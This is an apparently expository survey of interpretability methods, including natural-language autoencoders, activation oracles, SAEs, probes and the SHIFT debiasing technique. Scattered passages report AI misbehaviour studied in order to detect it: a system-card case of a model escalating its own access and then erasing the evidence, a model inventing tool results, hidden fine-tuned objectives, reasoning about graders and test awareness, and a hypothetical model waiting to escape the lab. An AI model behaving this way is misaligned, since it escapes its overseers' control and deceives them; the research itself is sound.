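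The activation oracle is one of two recent tools that describe activations in ordinary language. It is trained on labelled questions and answers, and it answers questions about activations, so the investigator has to think of what to ask. According to Denamganaï, earlier work by Karvonen and others showed that oracles can recover secrets that were fine-tuned into a model and appear nowhere in the conversation. But Li and others found that the transcript alone was enough to solve existing tests of such tools, and that the tools' descriptions often reflected their own knowledge instead of the subject model's.

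*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of models that describes an activation without needing a question about it. The *verbaliser* turns the activation into a short English description, and the *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers can't mark a description as right or wrong, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, but they can measure how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description.

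Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a clear account of the training. Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives the activation $\mathbf{h}$ in the slot where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short fragments. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $\mathbf{h}$. It reads the fragments and outputs an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert_2^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

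$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert_2^2}{E\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, so a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time and 1 is perfect. NLAs for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA counts as unsupervised because its training objective contains no concepts or labels. The objective does not require English either, so the NLA learns to write readable descriptions from generated text. In a preliminary stage, both models learn from pairs of an activation and Claude's summary of the text leading up to it. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of those summaries, so that it does not drift into a code only the reconstructor can use.

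An NLA also finds and names a concept in one step, so it has no unnamed entries to rank, whereas a researcher using an SAE can rank the latents before naming them. Anything the NLA's verbaliser leaves out is lost.

### Secrets that fine-tuning leaves in the weights

The part of a prompt before the user's message provides a clean test of the information argument. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on a developer's opening instructions don't depend on what the user asks later. If a fine-tuned model's activations on those instructions differ from the original model's, the difference comes entirely from the weights.

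In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models each trained to hide one of 20 secret words, like the models in Cywiński and colleagues' game. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model did not have to write anything. Most words appeared far more often in descriptions of the model trained to hide them than in descriptions of the others, although the NLA mentioned "book" for nearly every model.

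The same team compared methods on three models with emergent misalignment. An agent had to identify what each model had been trained on, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5:

| What the agent received | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Averaged activation differences (Minder and colleagues' method) | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA descriptions | 2.67 |
| Up to five questions to the models, no activations | 1.80 |

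All three white-box methods beat the black-box agent, and the simplest of the three did best. NLA descriptions tended to start with the style of a text, such as a blog post with financial advice, and the agent mistook the style for the main finding. The models had also been narrowly fine-tuned, which leaves unusually readable traces, so the scores probably overstate what the methods would find in an ordinary model.

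NLAs have also had some success with a better-hidden target. Šekrst and Geld report that an agent with an NLA identified the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' auditing game without the training data, which auditors with SAEs had not done.

### Knowledge that a weak reader misses

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether activations can help a reader who fails to draw the right conclusions from the text. They picked three properties that help a model predict the next word but chatbots have little practice reporting: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that stated the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then guessed each property from the document, and separately from NLA descriptions of its own activations on that document.

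Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question tested, so its activations held usable knowledge that it did not report when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions, so the documents did contain the clues, and a stronger model could use them.

The source of Qwen's improvement is also uncertain. In preliminary training, the verbaliser learned from Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of the features of each text that mattered most for predicting what came next. Some of the skill in noticing old-fashioned or foreign phrasing may therefore have come from Sonnet. Qwen also received several sampled descriptions at each of four to eight positions, which took a good deal of extra computation to produce.

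If activations mostly save work for weak readers, they become less useful as readers improve. They could still matter when the subject model is stronger than any available auditor, but this experiment did not test that case because it paired a strong auditor with a small subject.

In another test, more relevant to oversight, the researchers asked Qwen to look up a record or check a status with a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations on the invented text included phrases such as "mock license records". When Qwen had not made anything up, only about 1 per cent of descriptions suggested that it had. A transcript reader who noticed the broken tool could also work out that the answer was invented. The descriptions add some evidence that Qwen represented the answer as invented, which would make an honest mistake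 a less likely explanation.

An investigator can miss information that is in the activations by reading the wrong token or layer. The NLA named a hidden word far more often at the very start of the model's reply than anywhere else. On six of the secret-word models, it also did better with an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. Signs of invention appeared throughout the invented passage. Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text. This made the hidden word harder to find but made invention easier to detect, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

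### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. They imagine describing an activation as responding to apologetic words such as "sorry" and as representing the model's decision to break bad news gently. An investigator would care most about the second claim, but the first may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the second earns no reward for being true. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shift the reconstruction.

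Denamganaï measured something similar on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He fed competing descriptions to the reconstructor and checked which one produced an activation closer to the real one. The right description did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim altered. The standard error on the second figure was 6.7 points, so it is compatible with chance. One alteration replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Altering a claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 1.78 degrees for a light paraphrase that kept every claim true.

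The experiment could exaggerate the failure because it assumes the verbaliser's original description is true, and these descriptions often contain invented details. If the original claim was already wrong, an altered version is no worse, so there is no reason to expect the original to give a better reconstruction. The altered claims also concerned the conversation, so the result does not measure how well NLAs describe a model's plans or intentions. There is no obvious reason to expect NLAs to do better there, since the training reward does not distinguish between the two kinds of claim.

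Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner first trained one NLA on implausible claims. After the main training, it explained 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for a normal NLA, yet a language model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent for the normal one. Training for reconstruction had hardly penalised the implausible claims. In an independently developed version of the method, Chalnev's descriptions could be matched to the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A probe again looks like the better tool for a concept known in advance.

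Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by deleting them. As Šekrst and Geld recount, removing true claims about the text worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which suggests that the reward is slightly higher for true claims. But the trend was noisy, and the rate of invented claims did not fall during training.

More training can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their evaluation scores rose over the first 100 rounds. Scores for a book's period and for plausible methods of solving maths problems then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. They reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which a language model judge rewarded accurate ones, but when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge also rewards or penalises only claims it can check against the document and its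 likely continuations, which excludes claims about the studied model's reasoning.

Researchers can test such claims by intervening on the model. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", rebuilt the activation and steered the model with the difference. The model's choices changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but point out that it might just as well represent an instruction or a leaning towards certain outputs as a belief about rewards.

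### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

The largest test of whether these tools explain ordinary behaviour starts with a black-box search. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds unexpected behaviour and looks for its causes in four steps:

1. The subject model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat's real conversations.
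2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags anything unexpected that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An agent, also based on Opus 4.6, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the subject model gives 30 new answers, and another model uses the fixed question to count how many show the behaviour.
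4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10 remain.

In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 answers after the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

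The system produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma and 28,330 of Qwen3-8B. The larger Qwen run used fewer experiments per case and cost about 90 cents per investigation. A language model found thousands of specific, surprising behaviours by reading outputs, which is strong evidence for the objection's last premise. However, the language model needed guidance about what counts as surprising. With written criteria alone, it flagged dull and repetitive cases, so the researchers revised its instructions many times and gave it examples from a pool of 185.

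### No improvement over the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into a prediction test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by no more than 15, and excluded edits with effects in between. The false claims were plausible, since each came from an edit that the agent had chosen to try.

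They also kept only claims with a concrete cause and an effect that appeared again when another agent made the same edit, and dropped edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one tool. It could put questions to an activation oracle, or choose up to 32 tokens per call and receive either NLA descriptions or the names of the 15 most active SAE latents on each. The scores are AUCs on the Gemma claims:

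| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's performance, and two clearly worsened Gemini's. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the subject, with all 4,433 unfiltered claims, and with more or fewer tool calls and tokens. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success. On short transcripts, giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so that it could not pick the wrong tokens, made no difference either.

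The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, it changed its prediction on 10 to 16 per cent of claims, mostly to no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that did not, so its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

In one of the failures, the NLA's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of another tool in the prompt. The descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. The predictor had noticed where the name came from when it was given only the transcript.

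The tools usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. In a sample of 479 claims where the edit mattered, a judge found the cause explicitly stated in the NLA's output for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-based predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001.

The information argument allows activations an advantage over the transcript here. An investigator can't tell from a transcript with "max" and "min" what Gemma would have written if the parameters had been called `a` and `b`. However, an activation from the same run may not be enough either, because it records what the weights did with "max" and "min". To find out what they would do with other names, the investigator would have to run the model again or understand the weights. Karvonen and colleagues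 consider it possible that causal questions require access to the weights or to whole circuits, but also that the activations contain the answer and today's tools fail to extract it.

The test has other limits, which they acknowledge. Anyone who can run the subject model can try the edit and see the result, so predicting it is useful only as a stand-in for harder cases where no such check is possible. The test covers behaviour that someone has already noticed and that has a frequent, concrete cause in the prompt. The tools could read activations but not steer or otherwise intervene on them, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Reading internals may be most helpful for the uses that the test leaves out.

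Karvonen and colleagues used the same data to test whether models have special access to their own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was similar with the roles reversed.

Prompt edits can even reveal causes that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in four. No single transcript could show that the position on the list mattered, but finding this did not require activations.

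### Could a language model have guessed the cause?

Defenders of NLAs recommend them for generating hypotheses, which other methods can then check. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use on four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper. In one, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

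Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the Russian answers, it was among Opus 4.1's first three guesses in all ten attempts and Opus 4.5's in six.

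The objection's first premise mostly holds for the NLA's own successes. The test involves some hindsight, since the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Lindsey and colleagues had also published one of the four cases, rhyme planning, in 2025, so Opus 4.5 may have learned about it in training. But faulty training data is an obvious possibility when a model answers in the wrong language, and an investigator with a list of five possible causes can check them all.

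Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always get close to the cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. The difficult part would then be choosing between the guesses, and the tools did not help with that. They accept that generating hypotheses is more valuable in other work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual descriptions, where nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to explain.

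### Unspoken states in system cards

This kind of scanning has produced the best-known cases in which a model's internals seemed to show something its words did not. These cases come mainly from system cards, the reports developers publish about testing a new model.

Bazzani and Mossing describe an example from the card for Claude Opus 4.8. During training, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Researchers could not have learned this from a summary of the transcripts. The concept was already familiar, however. Karvonen and colleagues include reasoning about rewards and awareness of being tested among the hypotheses that auditors start with. The NLAs showed where the model reasoned this way, which was new, but a probe for "thinking about a grader" might have found the same transcripts.

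The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case that began with visible behaviour. An early version of the model found a way to give itself greater access to a computer system, then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately innocent-looking. Any reader who saw the model delete the evidence would suspect concealment, so the NLA was not needed to supply that concept. It added evidence about the motive, but reconstruction does not check claims of that type.

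Karvonen and colleagues mention similar uses in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, including a search for negative emotions that the models did not express. There are no independent answers to check such findings against, and they note that Anthropic hedged most of these examples. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses is sound advice when another method can test them, but that the tool is meant for hidden aims and unspoken beliefs, where such a test is hardest to find.

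Awareness of being tested is the state that researchers have checked most thoroughly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose it in advance and measured how often NLA descriptions mentioned it. Šekrst and Geld report that the team compared transcripts from evaluations with ordinary use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic. The frequency of mentions changed in the expected direction each time, even when the model itself never mentioned a test. Some internal state therefore tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this state might represent artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting, which would respond to the same changes. But a model that behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial would cause auditors much the same problem as one that believes it is being tested.

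Researchers can get firmer answers by creating the internal state deliberately. Denamganaï proposes steering a model towards different personas while keeping the transcript the same. A monitor that reads only the transcript could then do no better than chance, so any monitor that did better would have to be using the activations.

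## Separating mechanisms that the available data cannot separate

A model might tell people what it believes, or it might tell them what it predicts they believe. The two policies give the same correct answer on every question people can check, so labelled data cannot show which one the model follows. Samuel Marks used this example in the 2025 discussion of DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAEs. He put most of interpretability's expected value in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition", and only about 35 per cent in finding problems that nobody anticipated. An investigator with this problem can already name both mechanisms but lacks examples that separate them.

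Marks had made the problem precise in an earlier post, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs $D$ if

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

The two classifiers may still disagree on inputs outside $D$, where only one of them does what its developers intended. In the hard version of the problem, the investigator has no inputs on which they disagree. In the relaxed version, she has such inputs but doesn't know the correct answers. In both versions, she can read the classifiers' activations.

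The problem can arise without a deceptive model. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, also by Marks, describes a classifier for chest X-rays. All the training images with pneumonia come from hospital A and all the others from hospital B, so the classifier can do equally well in training by recognising the hospital or by recognising pneumonia.

### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

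Marks and others tested a possible solution, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time and their profession only 61.9 per cent.

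SHIFT repairs the classifier in four steps:

1. The researchers estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep the largest contributors. Here there were 67.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each latent and judges whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
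3. They set the irrelevant latents to zero, which is called *ablating* them.
4. If they wish, they retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

In the first step, a latent's contribution is the change in the classifier's loss $m$ when its value goes from $z$ to 0. Measuring this directly would mean running the model again for every latent, so the researchers estimate it from gradients:

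$$m(0) - m(z) \approx -z \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{\alpha_k z}$$

The fractions $\alpha_k$ run between 0 and 1, so the sum averages the gradient over values between 0 and $z$.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
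| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The figures are percentages on the balanced test set, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about half the time. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. The concept bottleneck probe is a concept bottleneck model that scores activations against concept vectors.

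With retraining, SHIFT did about as well on average as a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no biographies of male nurses or female professors from the dataset. Profession accuracy was 88.5 per cent both when they used their own judgement to choose which latents to ablate and when they used the balanced set's gender labels to choose 55 of them.

SHIFT needs a dictionary because a trained classifier is a single direction that mixes gender with profession, so a person can't inspect the two separately. Individual neurons don't solve this, since almost none were interpretable. The quality of the dictionary matters too. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with a specialised SAE and raised the worst group's accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent before retraining, though retraining removed nearly all the difference.

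*Sparse Feature Circuits* presents SHIFT as a method that works even if nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. In the 2025 discussion, however, Marks was not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation. He was impressed that researchers could remove a known one without labelled data that isolates gender.

### Deleting the gendered words

A much simpler method does equally well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased training set and trains an ordinary probe on the remaining text. Profession accuracy was 93.7 per cent, and 89.2 per cent for the worst group. The result depended on the layer, and a probe on the layer used in the original experiment reached only 86.5 per cent.

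The post also shows why deletion works. Ten of the 55 ablated latents belong to the model's embedding layer, which represents individual tokens before the model has combined them. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent for the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84 per cent and 58.5 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from latents for particular words. SHIFT may have succeeded only because ablating these latents amounts to deleting the words. If so, it would fail wherever deletion fails.

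Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and said this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated correlation. He maintained that the conceptual argument still holds, because interpretability could solve such problems when almost no other technique could. That claim is hard to assess from Bias in Bios. Like SHIFT, deleting gendered words requires no gender labels, but somebody has to know that gender is the problem and that a short list of words conveys it.

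A better test would use a concept that no list of words captures. The post suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, or to remove sycophancy from a reward model. Its author knew of promising results on more complex datasets, but not of any that separated concepts relevant to safety, such as sycophancy and correctness.

### Ordinary probes also expose bad data

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose ordinary probe had found the full stops in AI texts, got a similar result with CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it but were labelled grammatical had been mislabelled. A logistic regression on the ordinary activations revealed the same kind of error. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label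 on about 25 per cent of them.

The latent's one apparent advantage was on the mislabelled sentences, where it agreed with the language models much more often than the regression did. But all the classifiers were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. A classifier that fits the original labels less closely will naturally do better where those labels are wrong.

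In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Marks thought the lesson depended on the baseline. He regarded a probe that exposes a spurious correlation as arguably an interpretability technique itself, so its success counts against SAEs more than against reading activations.

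Marks also objected that most probing experiments do not test the use of SAEs he believes in, where a person who understands the latents decides which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, with language models in place of the person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the eight latents that best separated each of three datasets, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the AUC on unfamiliar test texts by 0.024 for one dataset and 0.052 for another, while the probe for the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were small compared with the accuracy the probes had lost on unfamiliar texts. The remaining latents, such as the one for "living room" in English, were relevant but did not generalise.

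### Writing the missing counterexamples

The objector can answer Bias in Bios more directly by adding the missing examples. If the data contains no male nurses or female professors, a language model can write their biographies for a fraction of a cent each. The training set then separates gender from profession, and an ordinary classifier can learn to predict profession without an SAE or any judgements about latents.

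A commenter in the 2025 discussion had similar doubts about Marks's whole category. He did not expect the problem to arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. Marks partly agrees. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers the slogan "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem," and advises people outside research to try to get better data first.

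Generated counterexamples should work when somebody can name the confound and vary it in text without changing the correct label. Gender in biographies meets both conditions, since a nurse remains a nurse when "she" becomes "he". But if every male nurse and female professor is generated and every other biography is real, a flexible classifier could fit the data perfectly by using gender one way for real biographies and the opposite way for generated ones. It would then misclassify real male nurses. Generating all four groups, or editing the real biographies, would avoid this.

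The X-rays meet only one of the conditions. The hospital is easy to name as the confound, but a language model cannot produce an X-ray of the same patient taken at another hospital. Researchers would have to work out which image features identify the hospital or collect new images, which Marks notes could mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

### When nobody knows the correct label

Generated data helps even less when a model may be reporting what people believe rather than what is true. Telling these apart requires questions that well-informed people get wrong. A language model can write many hard questions, but someone has to know the answers to label them correctly, and anyone who could demonstrate an answer would also correct the well-informed people. Developers could train on questions that laypeople get wrong and experts get right, which would rule out a model that repeats what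 laypeople believe, but not one that repeats what experts believe. A probe trained on easy questions might generalise to the hard ones, but nobody could check its answers there.

In other cases, the correct label is obvious but the input is nearly impossible to write. Marks imagines a model that behaves well until it is certain it can escape from the laboratory. Misbehaviour would be easy to recognise, but the model may wait for evidence of a real opportunity, which is very hard to fake. He suggests staging an opportunity and changing the model's activations so that it no longer represents the situation as a test. This requires access to the model's internals, but not necessarily an SAE. A difference-in-means vector from generated stories about tests and real situations might be enough, so generated labels and white-box methods can be combined.

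SHIFT does not solve the harder of these problems either, as Marks acknowledges in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. He expects a person to fail completely at judging the latents when one stands for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans". Both would be active on much the same texts, so telling them apart would be as hard as the original problem. A commenter pointed out that some warning signs might remain, such as the classifier using a latent for how smart the questioner is to decide its answer.

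Another commenter doubted that SHIFT had worked without the missing data, because the researchers had interpreted the latents using the Pile, a large collection of general text that would include biographies unlike those in the training set. Marks expected that the training biographies alone would have been enough, because a person can see from them that a latent is active on female pronouns. Those biographies could not strictly rule out that the latent is active only on female pronouns that refer to nurses. Marks thought this interpretation far-fetched, but granted that similar ones might be harder to dismiss in larger models.

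Two mechanisms are easier to tell apart when they involve recognisably different concepts. The model in Marks's auditing game had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and naming Python variables in an unconventional style. It had learned to believe that reward models favour all of these habits, though they could also have been unrelated quirks. Interpretability techniques could detect that the model represented such reward-model biases when it showed the habits. Marks adds that some behavioural techniques also work well in this game.

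A reading of a model's internals may not persuade many people by itself. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence of misalignment must rest at least partly on behaviour. Evidence of malign reasoning in the activations could be convincing if it also predicted what the model did. This check can't separate two models that behave identically on the available inputs, so an investigator would have to intervene on the activations and see whether the behaviour changed.

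### Mechanisms as discoveries

A mechanism can also be worth discovering when nobody suspects a problem with the model. Peng and colleagues cite two findings by Lindsey and colleagues, on rhyming couplets and on addition, as evidence that SAEs discover unknown concepts. The latents came from *transcoders*, though, which are similar to SAEs but use one layer's activations to construct the output of a later layer.

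In the couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", the model could have chosen "rabbit" at the line break and written towards it, or written word by word and looked for a rhyme at the end. The finished couplet fits both explanations. More couplets would help somewhat, because a model without a plan should sometimes reach the end of a line with no rhyme that fits. But a fluent model might rarely get stuck, even without a plan.

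An active "rabbit" latent at the line break might not affect the output, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened there. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a latent for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". Intervening before the line began changed how it ended, as we would expect if the model had planned the ending.

A supervised probe for the plan would need no outside labels. Researchers could have the model write thousands of couplets and label the activation at each line break with the word that later ended the couplet. To intervene, they could use a difference-in-means vector between lines ending in "rabbit" and lines ending in "habit". Someone would have to think to look for a plan at the line break, but rhyme planning was one of the causes that older Claude models usually guessed. It was also a case study for natural-language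 autoencoders, which gives the finding some support from a different method.

A model that answers 95 to "36 + 59" might have memorised the sum, or might add the digits and carry the one. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel pathways, one that estimates the rough total and another that computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. They tested this account by suppressing latents and observing the effect on the model's output. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one, so its explanation would have misled an investigator. Errors might have revealed the parallel pathways, since a fault in the rough estimate could leave the last digit correct, but a model that adds well makes few errors to study.

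Labels for addition are easy to produce, because anyone can compute a sum. Probes for "the total ends in 5" and "the total is about 90" would be easy to train, but both would probably succeed whatever the mechanism, because a model about to write 95 is likely to represent both facts somewhere. The discovery was how the parts connect, which a list of concepts does not show, whether the list comes from an SAE or a language model. The 1,036 concepts in the Feature Stories dictionary have more than a million possible directed connections. Researchers can estimate connections between latents from gradients, and in principle could do the same for vectors built from generated data, though those vectors might leave more of each activation unexplained.

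*Sparse Feature Circuits* measured how complete this kind of account is. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not with the nearer word "managers". Pythia-70M has latents that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others that detect the boundaries of the clause in between and help carry that information past it. Let $m(C)$ be the model's average preference for the correct verb when only the parts in a proposed circuit $C$ work normally and everything else is fixed at its average value. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

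$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is a circuit with nothing in it. A score of 1 means the circuit fully accounts for the preference. Averaged over four types of sentence, circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of it, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours the latents, since their circuits also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which can carry a lot of information. For the athlete sentence, the researchers limited the circuit to 86 parts so that they could interpret it by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21. The account that people could read therefore left most of the behaviour unexplained.

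Human judgement also affects the result. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post who liked the transcoder work noted that researchers must prune enormous graphs of connections and may need to adjust the latents by hand, because they no longer assume that transcoders recover the model's true components. Interventions help guard against a mistaken account, but they test only the connections that the researchers kept.

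The strongest case for unsupervised discovery of mechanisms may be a further experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which nobody had specified even the behaviour. The experiment automatically grouped passages by the activations and gradients they produced in Pythia-70M, then computed a circuit for each group. In one group, the model predicted the word "to", which looked like a single behaviour, but the circuit showed two mechanisms. One latent promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive, as in "want to go", while another was active on the objects of verbs and prepositions and promoted "to" after those. The researchers had no systematic way to evaluate such groups. But a summary of the model's outputs would probably have listed only one behaviour, and somebody would have had to suspect a second mechanism before writing examples to separate the two.
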